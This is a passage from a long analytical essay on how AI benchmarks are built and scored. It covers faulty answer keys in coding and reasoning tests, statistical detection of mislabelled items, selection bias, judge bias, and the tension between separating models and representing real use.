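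HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question version that now counts towards the Intelligence Index, comes from the same two organisations. Half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis calls it a refined version but gives no error rate and doesn't describe how the makers checked the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half. Assuming it never matched a wrong answer key, this sets a rough upper limit on wrong keys of 22% for reasoning and 42% for knowledge. GPT-6 Astra also scored 78% on reasoning but 50% on knowledge, so all of the separation between the two models comes from the knowledge half, where the possible error rate is higher.

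### Audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks use hidden tests instead of an answer key. In each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a model must repair real open-source software, and the repair counts only if it passes all the tests. OpenAI built this set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, but they still missed many faults.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a model that writes a working repair under another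 name fails.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The faults are concentrated among the failures, as in the worked example.

Faulty tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that it knew from the software's later release notes, and the tests required that parameter. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best published score (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI has not shown that memory explains all 31, but a model could gain a lead of that size without being any better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

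OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per problem, working in parallel, found 249 (34.1%). Both figures may be too low, because neither group reviewed the problems the filter passed.

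Models pass some of the broken problems. If they failed them all, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some problems have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, which hides differences between models. Others have overly strict tests that a model can pass by guessing or remembering a detail, which creates differences that have little to do with skill.

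Questions written by specialists can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The correction in June dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the full set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

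### Finding suspect items from the models' answers

Expert review is expensive, so it helps to know which items to check first. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel based a test on this idea, using the four-parameter formula of item response theory, in which d is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model. They fitted each item's curve twice, once with d set to 1, so that the pass rate rises with ability, and once with d set to 0, so that it falls. The test flags an item if the falling curve fits the answers better.

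They applied the test to 19,164 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. In most of the benchmarks, a model picks the better of two or more responses. The rest are multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The test flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, excluding those where either answer was defensible, 95% were mislabelled. Of all 874, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of taste.

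The test also missed roughly 550 mislabelled or subjective items, about 3% of those it did not flag. It caught about 700, so an evaluator who checked only the flagged items would find a little over half of all such items.

These accuracy figures rely on GPT-5.4, which judged the labels after reading other models' arguments for and against them. Land and Bikel acknowledge that this is a weak substitute for human review, since the test is designed to detect disagreement between strong models and the answer key. Removing GPT-5.4's answers from the data barely changed which items the test flagged. But if strong models share a mistake, the test may flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 may judge it wrong.

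Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key is much simpler than curve fitting and worked nearly as well, with 91.5% accuracy on its top 200 items compared with 95%. Curve fitting was less accurate with fewer models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, it was right 98% of the time with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

Some flagged items are probably sound. The test flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond items whose answers two independent experts had confirmed. Land and Bikel count these as false alarms and think weaker models guessed while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option. Nobody can distinguish this from a wrong answer key using the models' answers alone, so an expert has to check each flagged item before anyone changes or removes it.

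The test can't check an item that every model fails, because there is no rising or falling pattern to fit. A benchmark that admits only such items needs expert review before release. Its makers can use models' answers to check the items later, once some newer models begin to pass.

Known errors can also help explain a suspicious lead. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, whose scores developers use to train other models. It ranked high on a leaderboard of such models, and on the preference benchmarks it matched 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for its peers. The labels may have been in its training data, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which. An evaluator can still recalculate the ranking without the flagged items and see how much of the lead remains.

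### Gaps that arise by chance

Even a perfect answer key leaves room for luck. Take 200 tasks with 25 items each and two equal models that pass any item half of the time. The standard error of the gap on one task is √(2 × 0.25 / 25), or about 14 points. By chance, roughly one task in ten will show a gap of at least 23 points, which makes about 20 tasks. (Scores on 25 items move in steps of 4 points, and an exact calculation gives about 24 tasks with a gap of at least 24 points.)

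An evaluator looking for separation would keep those 20 tasks. Each is equally likely to favour either model, but the two models' leads will rarely cancel exactly. The standard error of the average gap is 1 point over all 200 tasks, but about 6.6 points over the 20 selected tasks, because every gap in the selection is large. An evaluator who treated the 500 remaining items as an ordinary sample would calculate a standard error of only 3.2 points, and would find a "significant" difference between two equal models about 35% of the time instead of 5%.

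The remedy is to select on one half of the data and rank on the other:

1. Divide each task's items into two random halves, keeping near-copies and questions about the same passage together.
2. Use the first half to choose the tasks or set their weights.
3. Compare the models on the second half of the chosen tasks.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two results.

Luck on the first half doesn't affect the second, so the two equal models will have an average gap of zero there. A real difference will appear again, at its true size on average. If one model truly leads by 10 points on a task, the evaluator in the example would select that task only when luck had widened the gap to 23 points or more, but the gap on the second half would still average 10 points.

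Splitting each task's 25 items into halves of 12 and 13 raises the standard error of one task's gap from 14 to 20 points. Swapping the halves or writing more items recovers some of the lost precision.

Repeating the same items can't fully replace a second half, but it shows how often a model's result on an item is a fluke. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models passed 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and close variants. Four independent attempts with a 97% chance of success would all succeed 89% of the time, so much of the drop is what chance would produce. An evaluator who kept every item that a model failed once would therefore keep many that it would pass the next time.

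The hard subset of the physics test CritPt that Artificial Analysis uses has a mild version of this problem, because it leaves out only the problems that seven models each solved in all five attempts. If every model had a 98% chance of solving a certain problem, all 35 attempts would succeed only 49% of the time. About half of such problems would stay in the subset because of one or two unlucky attempts. New runs of the same models would show which failures were due to luck.

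The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam ranks models using confidence intervals, to keep people from reading too much into small gaps. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Scale AI lists one model at 54.8% and the next five between 44.3% and 46.5%, and by this rule all five share second place. The rule allows for ordinary sampling error, but the intervals would be too narrow if someone had chosen the questions because they separated these same models.

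### Dependence on the models used for selection

A set of items can separate the models whose results were used to choose it and still separate other models poorly. Splitting the items into halves won't reveal this, since both halves are tested on the same models.

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain carries over. Their method, BSDProbe, ranks six models by strength and has each one answer every item 20 times. It then fits a curve to each item that shows where in that order the pass rate rises, and how sharply. It sends an item to a reviewer if weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. Among the remaining items, it favours those with a sharp, well-supported rise, while covering different levels of difficulty.

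Hu and colleagues used this to pick 100 items from each of six benchmarks. To measure separation, they added up the score gaps between neighbouring models on the 100 items and divided by the total for the full benchmark, so a ratio of 2 means the gaps are twice as wide. They always measured separation among the same six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, but chose the items using either those models or a mixed group of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models.

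| Benchmark | Random items | Chosen with Qwen3 | Chosen with the mixed group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 0.99 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| PopQA | 1.00 | 6.06 | 3.28 |
| TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.68 | 1.04 |

When items were chosen with models other than Qwen3, a little over a quarter of the gain over random items remained on GPQA. The share was 45% on PopQA and 11% on TriviaQA, which both test factual knowledge. The figures for items chosen with Qwen3 are therefore a poor guide to how well those items would separate a new set of models.

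The choice of items can also change the order of the models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, items chosen with Qwen3 ranked the Qwen3 models exactly as the full benchmark did. With items chosen by the mixed group, Kendall's τ fell to 0.72 on average, equivalent to about two of the 15 pairs changing places. The separation ratio was still 1.23, because the formula counts reversed gaps as zero. An evaluator who looked only at the ratio would not notice the reversals.

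Whether an item looks faulty also depends on which models are tested. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the program flagged 3.8% of items with an older Qwen family and 28.1% with the mixed group. On GPQA, it flagged 48% to 58% with every group. Half of GPQA's answers are very unlikely to be wrong, because experts validated them and Land and Bikel's test flagged only 4% of the benchmark's Diamond subset. More probably, the models have different strengths or the strongest ones choose the same wrong options. Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to check an item, though they did find real mistakes among the flagged items they inspected, including duplicate options and incorrect answers.

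Keeping only the items that certain models failed also puts those models at a disadvantage, as the admission filter of Humanity's Last Exam showed. A fresh run removes only some of this disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each pass half of 1,000 items, and the evaluator keeps the 500 that A failed. If A's failures were pure luck, A would pass about half of the 500 on a second attempt. If they all came from gaps in A's knowledge, A would score zero again, while B might still pass many of the items. To be fair to both, the evaluator can choose the items with models that won't appear in the ranking. When that is impossible, the evaluator can repeat the selection several times, leaving out one developer's models each time, and compare those models with the others only on the items selected without them.

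### Graders and formatting

Grading errors can separate two equally accurate models. Suppose both models answer 80% of the items correctly, but the grading program marks 5% of one model's correct answers wrong because of how they are written. That model will score 76%. With 500 items, the 4-point gap is 1.5 standard errors, so an evaluator might dismiss it as noise. With 2,000 items, it is 3.1 standard errors and looks convincing. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the same fault affects both halves.

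Some benchmarks have answer keys that favour a certain style. RM-Bench tests whether a model can recognise the better of two responses. Its conversation items pair a correct response with one that has added factual errors. In the hardest version, the correct response is short and the flawed one is detailed. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of these items, against 13% to 15% in the two easier versions. They argue that the short response is sometimes so bare that the detailed one is better despite its error. On such items, a model that prefers brevity will outscore one that prefers detail, even if both can spot the error.

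Formatting instructions cause similar problems. In one mathematics item from another benchmark, JudgeBench, the model taking the original test had to repeat the letter of its answer five times. Both responses gave the correct letter but ignored the instruction, yet the key marks one as better. Land and Bikel removed this item before fitting their curves because the models' votes were tied.

Many benchmarks now use language models as graders, which may favour responses from models in their own family. As a precaution, AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, uses panels of three judges, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The program assigns each decision to one judge, rather than having all three vote, and balances the assignments across the panel.

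This should largely even out favouritism among the three developers, but models from other developers would still be at a disadvantage. If each judge added 6 points to its own family's scores and made a third of the decisions, models from all three developers would gain 2 points. A model from a fourth developer would then appear 2 points worse than an equally good model from one of the three.

Judges can also differ on what counts as correct. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam uses o3-mini to compare each answer with the key, and Scale AI warns that another judge or prompt could give slightly different results in borderline cases, such as those that depend on how precise a number has to be. An evaluator can check whether a gap depends on the judge by having a second judge from an unrelated developer grade the same answers and having people review the disagreements. Hiding the models'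 names before grading also helps, as does converting the answers to one format, unless the test is partly meant to measure formatting.

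## Separation against representativeness of real use

A task set chosen to separate models can mislead users even when every answer key is right and every gap between models is real. It leaves out tasks that all the leading models do well, though these may make up most of what people use the models for. The table shows the scores from the first section's four-task example as failures per 1,000 requests.

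| Task | Requests | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email | 600 | 24 | 36 |
| Coding | 250 | 50 | 65 |
| Long documents | 100 | 40 | 38 |
| Logic puzzles | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **154** | **164** |

Models A and B score 96 and 94 on email, so email barely separates them by score. But A fails on 12 fewer emails than B, which nearly cancels B's advantage of 15 on puzzles. An evaluator who removes email because of its small gap removes 60% of the requests and more than a fifth of B's failures.

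Separating the leading models can conflict with representing real use because people tend to give models the work that models already do well, and scores on that work bunch together near the top. If the leading models differed most on the most common work, the same items would serve both aims.

### The older argument from educational testing

Teachers met this problem long before AI evaluators did. During the Second World War, Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing them with earlier trainees, which was a sensible way to fill a limited number of places. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, in which pupils learn in small steps and the designers revise the material until nearly everyone succeeds. When the teaching worked, scores bunched near the top and comparisons between pupils lost their meaning, as ASCD's history of the idea recounts.

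In 1969 Popham and Husek argued that much of the standard theory of testing did not suit criterion-referenced tests, which measure pupils against a description of what they should know. Popham's *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (ASCD, 1999) explains how choosing items for spread affects a test's content. A national test often has only 40 to 50 items per subject. To spread out pupils' scores with so few items, developers prefer those that 40% to 60% of pupils answer correctly, and they usually drop those that 80% or more get right. But pupils often do well on the important content that teachers stress, so the better teachers teach something, the less likely it is to stay on the test.

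In the same way, once every developer has trained its models to write good emails, the email items in an AI benchmark stop separating the models, and an evaluator may remove them. Scores then no longer reflect that work, and developers can't use the benchmark to detect whether a later model has become worse at writing emails.

Popham objected to using these tests to judge schools, though he thought they compared pupils very well. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that separates models can rank them well on the tasks it still contains but be a poor measure of how well they do people's work.

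The items that replace the easy ones can also cause problems. Popham describes a science item in which 11- and 12-year-olds read that fruits contain seeds and then choose which of four foods is not a fruit: an orange, a pumpkin, an apple or celery. Children who have eaten celery at home have an advantage. Items that depend on family background or natural ability appeal to test developers because they spread pupils' scores out well, but they are poor measures of teaching.

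*Item discrimination*, a paper on educational measurement, gives a more technical version of this warning. An item may discriminate sharply because it also measures an unwanted trait that tends to go with the intended one. Treating the most discriminating items as the best encourages this fault, and weighting items by their discrimination may make it worse. In an AI knowledge test, for example, questions with images might discriminate well simply because weaker models often cannot read images.

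Other researchers disputed the idea that a criterion-referenced test doesn't need items on which scores vary. Woodson argued in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* that this idea confuses one sample with the whole population. Everyone in a particular class may pass an item, but some members of the population the test was designed for must fail it. This is a useful rule for deciding which easy items to keep. A small model may still fail an email item that ten leading models pass, and so may a new version of a model that its developer has accidentally made worse. If no model that anyone might consider using would fail the item, it can be removed.

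Linn (1980), in *Issues of validity for criterion-referenced measures*, argued that evaluators should judge a test's content by looking at its items, not at how people answered them. Applied to AI, this means a table of model scores cannot show whether a benchmark covers office email properly. Someone has to compare its items with the emails people ask models to write. Linn added that good content is necessary but not sufficient, because each use of a score needs its own evidence.

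The debate never produced one agreed method. In *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, Livingston (1980) reviewed ten years of work and found several different answers to some of the questions that Popham and Husek had raised. He traced part of the disagreement to Glaser's original article, which combined an absolute standard of quality with a detailed description of behaviour. AI evaluators who call a model "good at email" may likewise mean either that it passes 90% of the items or that it can do certain things, such as declining an invitation politely.

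### Filtered and random prompts from WildChat

The Arena-Hard paper compares prompts filtered for quality with prompts taken at random from real use. Li and colleagues ran their filter, BenchBuilder, on 150,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They took two prompts from each of the 125 best topics and compared these 250 prompts with 250 random ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to both sets.

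The filtered prompts clearly separated 86.7% of model pairs, and the random prompts separated 75.6%. Agreement with the Chatbot Arena ranking differed far more, at 88.6% for the filtered prompts and 36.4% for the random ones. Agreement here is the net score described earlier, in which reversed pairs count against the benchmark.

The published percentages fit a comparison of ten models, which form 45 pairs. They also imply that the agreement score leaves out one pair that the Arena itself could not separate. The numbers of pairs can then be worked out:

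| | Filtered prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs clearly separated | 39 | 34 |
| Same order as the Arena | 39 | 25 |
| Opposite order | 0 | 9 |
| Net agreement, out of 44 | 88.6% | 36.4% |
| Rank correlation with the Arena | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The filter therefore added only five separated pairs. It mainly affected the order of the models, since nine pairs ranked in the opposite order to the Arena on the random prompts, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

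Noisy judgments on random prompts may explain part of this result. Many of these prompts are greetings or vague requests that any model can answer decently, so the judge has little basis for choosing between the answers. But chance alone cannot explain nine confident reversals. If two models were equally good, their intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, so 45 such pairs would produce at least one false separation about a quarter of the time.

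A consistent bias in the judge could explain them. The confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's decisions, so they don't account for any bias that affects all of those decisions. Li and colleagues found such a bias on their hard prompts. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. Style probably matters even more on easy prompts, where both answers are usually correct.

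The other reading is that the models rank differently in ordinary use than in the Arena. Random Arena prompts help to distinguish the two readings, because they come from the same source as the votes. If GPT-4 Turbo judged as people do, 500 random Arena prompts should roughly reproduce the Arena ranking. Two such sets reached agreement scores of only 57.5% and 66.1%, compared with 84.2% for the filtered prompts. A different mix of tasks cannot explain that shortfall, so the judge must account for much of it.

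The judge may not fully explain the WildChat result, though. In another test with ten models, random Arena prompts clearly separated 31 pairs in one set and 29 in the other. The same arithmetic gives at most three reversals in either set, compared with nine for WildChat. Some of the extra reversals could come from a real difference between what ChatGPT users and Arena visitors ask for, or from a different choice of ten models. To find out, people would have to vote on answers to random WildChat prompts.

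Human votes on the Arena rank models slightly differently on hard prompts than on all English prompts. The Arena-Hard benchmark's ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the votes on hard prompts and 0.93 with the votes on all English prompts. The difference was small, but the models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to much weaker ones such as Vicuna 33B. A mostly stable order across so wide a range is little evidence that two leading models with similar scores would keep the same order.

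A benchmark can also agree closely with the Arena without being representative of real use. In a sample of 75,000 Arena queries, only 17.9% had at least six of the seven qualities the filter looks for. About 35% called for problem-solving and 39% for technical accuracy. A benchmark built from the top 18% of queries may rank models as Arena voters do, but its scores don't show how often a model succeeds on the other 82%.

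The Arena also represents real use imperfectly. People who visit a site to compare two anonymous models may type a riddle to test them, and they have little reason to upload a confidential contract. A vote records which answer someone preferred at the time, so it doesn't show whether the code in that answer later worked. Agreement with the Arena is therefore useful evidence that a benchmark reflects people's preferences, but an evaluator who wants to know how well models do office work also needs to test them on a sample of office tasks.

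### What happens to failures on easy tasks

Dropping easy tasks also hides the failures that remain on them. As the previous section described, even the strongest models occasionally fail on prompts that people find easy.

Small failure rates matter most when a model works through many steps without supervision. Suppose an agent has to send 20 routine emails, and a single failure makes the whole job fail. If model A succeeds on 96% of emails and model B on 94%, and failures are independent, A completes the job 44% of the time and B 29%, so a 2-point gap on single emails becomes a 15-point gap on the job.

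Scoring whole jobs instead of single emails widens the gap between the two models but does not make the test more efficient. Separating them this way would take about 75 jobs, or 1,500 emails, compared with about 910 emails scored one at a time. If failures are independent, it takes fewer emails to measure the failure rate on single emails and calculate the rate for whole jobs from it. Whole jobs are still worth testing, because real failures may not be independent. A model might correct an early mistake, or repeat it in all 20 emails.

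Easy items also help detect when an update makes a model worse. A model with a 99% success rate will fail about 3 of 300 routine emails. If the update lowers its success rate to 95%, it will fail about 15, a clear decline on items that barely separated the earlier models from one another.

### Why safety thresholds need absolute scores

A safety rule usually sets a limit that every model must stay within. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that gives unsafe answers to more than 1% of harmful requests. Such a rule does not depend on how other models score, so if every model exceeds the limit, even the safest one fails.

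Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, show that far fewer items are needed when they are chosen only for ranking. They applied the adaptive testing method of Hofmann and colleagues to six safety benchmarks with up to 82 models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 adversarial prompts, six items per model (99.9% fewer) were enough to rank held-out models with a correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark.

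Six items are too few to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a 1% limit. If a model answers six random requests safely, the evaluator can rule out only a failure rate above 39%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 safe answers in a row. Adaptive selection can do better, but only by relying on a fitted statistical model of how safety varies from item to item.

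Success in the study means preserving the ranking. If the number of unsafe answers doubled for every model, the rank correlation would still be perfect, even though several models might have crossed the limit. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduce each answer to safe or unsafe. They explain that this suits their statistical method, but it treats a mildly improper answer the same as a dangerous one.

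When building fixed subsets for use with every model, the researchers first discard items with almost no variance in the responses. With at most 82 models per benchmark, their cut-off removes only items on which all the models gave the same result. Removing these items does no harm to a ranking, but it is a serious loss when testing against a threshold, because a new model that failed a request every earlier model had handled safely would be especially worrying.

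Separating models can still be useful when most of them score near the maximum. On a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that scores of 0.957 and 0.999 correspond to abilities nearly five units apart. The first model gave 43 unsafe answers and the second gave 1. Describing both as "above 95%" would hide this large difference. But the counts already show it, and they are easier to compare with a 1% limit on unsafe answers than an ability on a scale without a natural zero.

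An evaluator could also choose items that are most informative near the limit, instead of near the leading models' abilities. This would separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, as a safety decision requires. The fitted curves can convert an ability back into an expected failure rate on the whole benchmark. On the data used for fitting, they reproduced the average results on single items with a typical error of 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. That check doesn't cover the failure rates of new models, so the evaluator would have to test the conversion before using it to approve a release.

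The researchers also doubt that safety is a single ability, since a model may refuse direct requests for harm but follow instructions hidden in a document. A separate threshold for each kind of harm would keep good results on one from offsetting bad results on another.

### How benchmarks sample real work

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences for *Measuring what Matters*. About 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations.

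Sampling was often informal. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included items drawn at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 39% relied at least partly on data that happened to be available. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so current industry practice may differ.

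Convenient data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's success on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle the larger, messier numbers in a company's accounts, even though both tasks would be labelled "mathematics".

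Some newer benchmarks take their tasks from paid work. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects. These tasks are much closer to real work than logic puzzles, but they differ from what people currently give to models. Short questions, private letters and homework hardly appear in freelance contracts. A sample of occupations also needs weights. If all 44 occupations counted equally, each would make up 2.3% of the score, whether it employed a few thousand people or several million.

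People rarely give a model tasks they expect it to fail, so an average weighted by current use gives little weight to work that a better model could take over. A company choosing a chatbot for next month should weight tasks by current use, but one deciding whether to hand whole projects to a model next year would learn more from a sample of those projects, even if nobody gives them to a model today.

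Realistic work can also separate models, as the results on Claw-Eval-Live, the benchmark of office and computer work, showed. Long jobs leave more room for mistakes than single questions, so an evaluator who needs more separation can look for longer or harder ordinary work before turning to rare tasks. However, such jobs take a lot of time to prepare and grade, so benchmarks usually include few of them, which makes the gaps between models less certain.

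### Designs that serve both purposes

An evaluator can weight each task by its share of use and select items for separation only within tasks. In the invented example, email would keep 60% of the weight, but the evaluator would replace routine emails with harder ones. With the harder email items from the section on measurement, A scores about 55 on email and B about 45, and A's use-weighted lead grows from 1 point to 5.8. The order is right, but the lead is much larger than the difference most users would notice.

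Fixed weights don't always preserve the ranking. If the evaluator finds no better email items but widens the gap on puzzles from 30 to 50 points, A's leads on email and coding are worth 1.2 and 1.5 points, while B's leads on long documents and puzzles are worth 0.2 and 2.5. The totals are equal, so A's overall lead disappears even though puzzles still have only 5% of the weight. Selection can therefore change a ranking simply because it can widen the gap more on some tasks than on others.

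Opinion pollsters interview extra people from a small group, then reduce the weight of each person's answers so that the group counts only for its real share of the population. An evaluator can do the same with difficult items. If 10% of emails are tricky, such as a reply to an angry customer, the evaluator can make them more than 10% of the test but weight the results so that they count for 10% of the score.

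| Type of email | Share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 90% | 99 | 98 |
| Tricky | 10% | 69 | 58 |
| **All email** | **100%** | **96** | **94** |

A simple random sample would need about 910 emails for the 2-point gap to reach significance. If the evaluator instead samples 330 routine emails and 145 tricky ones, and weights the groups 90% and 10%, about 475 emails are enough. The scores remain 96 and 94 on average, so they still describe real use and a buyer can compare them with a fixed standard. Without the weights, the scores would be about 90 and 86, which would double the gap and make both models look worse than they are.

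The evaluator has to identify the tricky emails before the test, from their content or from other models' results, and has to know their share of real use. If tricky emails made up 20% of use instead of 10%, A's true average would be 93 and B's would be 90. The method makes a sample more efficient, but it cannot correct wrong assumptions about real use. Bean and colleagues recommend dividing tasks into groups and sampling from each, and note that a small, well-designed sample can be more valid than a larger one.

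Results from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of seven areas of safety, show what can go wrong without such groups. Spagliardi and colleagues chose 3,000 of its 11,435 items in several ways and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full test.

| Method of choosing items | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|
| Most informative for each model | 0.82 |
| Fixed set that most reduces uncertainty | 0.82 |
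| The same, with equal numbers from four levels of difficulty | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.97 |

Selecting the most informative items did worse than selecting at random. The scoring method didn't cause the loss, because random items scored by estimated ability also reached a correlation of 0.97. Spreading the selection over four levels of difficulty recovered more than half of the loss, but slightly reduced the correlation on some other benchmarks. Random selection is very easy to include as a comparison, and evaluators should have to show that a subset chosen to separate models beats it.

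Some easy items can stay in the benchmark as a separate check, with a fixed passing score and no influence on the ranking. For instance, the evaluator would report that a model passed 297 of 300 routine email tasks, and investigate if the next version passed only 285. This check can detect a decline on easy tasks without reducing separation in the main score. Its items need rewording from time to time, since developers may otherwise train on them.

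Another simple way to separate the two aims is to publish two scores, one weighted by use and one weighted by spread. In the invented example, A leads narrowly on the use-weighted score and B leads widely on the spread-weighted score. A buyer would see from the opposite rankings that the choice of model depends on the tasks, and from the four task scores that puzzles cause most of the difference. A publisher who put only the spread-weighted score in the headline would lose most of this benefit, because developers and journalists would quote B's large lead.

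A use-weighted score also depends on how the publisher measures use. The shares in the example count requests, but a coding request may take more time or be worth more than an email request. If each coding request counted four times, A's lead would grow from 1 point to 3.1. If the publisher releases the task scores along with the weights, readers can apply their own weights, as users can in the voting schemes described earlier.

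Automatic methods could in principle aim for difficulty and realism together. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, developed BeTaL, which adjusts the settings of a task generator until a chosen model reaches a target score. In a task about objects on a grid, for example, the settings include the size of the grid and the number of moves. The program works in rounds:

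1. A designer model reads a description of the task and proposes settings.
2. A simulator uses them to generate problems with known answers.
3. The target model attempts the problems.
4. The designer model receives the score and proposes new settings.
5. After ten rounds, the program keeps the settings that came closest to the target.

Dsouza and colleagues tested it on arithmetic, grid problems and a simulated airline help desk, with target scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini. With GPT-5 as the designer, the average gap between actual and target scores on newly generated problems ranged from 5.3 to 13.2 percentage points. The paper describes this kind of result as two to four times better than the alternatives, but with GPT-5 the improvement over a random search that reuses its best earlier settings was about one and a half times, with wide margins of error.

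Aiming for a score of 50% from one model does not guarantee that a benchmark will separate models. This target sets the difficulty at which items could be most informative about that model, but other models with similar abilities might pass and fail the same ones. The designer would need scores from several models to aim for separation directly.

Dsouza and colleagues name realism as a property that the method could target, but their experiments target only difficulty. The airline task shows why realism and difficulty need separate controls. Some of its settings come from real users' instructions, and another is the number of passengers in a booking. If most real bookings are for one or two people, a designer that makes the test harder by adding passengers will produce a difficult test of rare bookings.

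An evaluator could prevent this by fixing the number of passengers to match real bookings and letting the designer change only the other settings. A softer version would add a penalty that grows as the generated tasks move away from real ones:

total miss = |actual score − target score| + λ × distance from real use

The constant λ sets how much difficulty the evaluator will give up for realism. The distance could be the share of bookings that would have to change for the test to match real ones. Suppose the target is 50% and λ is 0.5. A set of ordinary bookings that matches real use exactly, and on which the model scores 60%, has a total miss of 10 points. A harder set that hits 50% but differs from real use in 40% of its bookings has a total miss of 20 points (0.5 × 40), so the program would keep the ordinary set. The evaluator needs a record of real bookings to calculate the distance.
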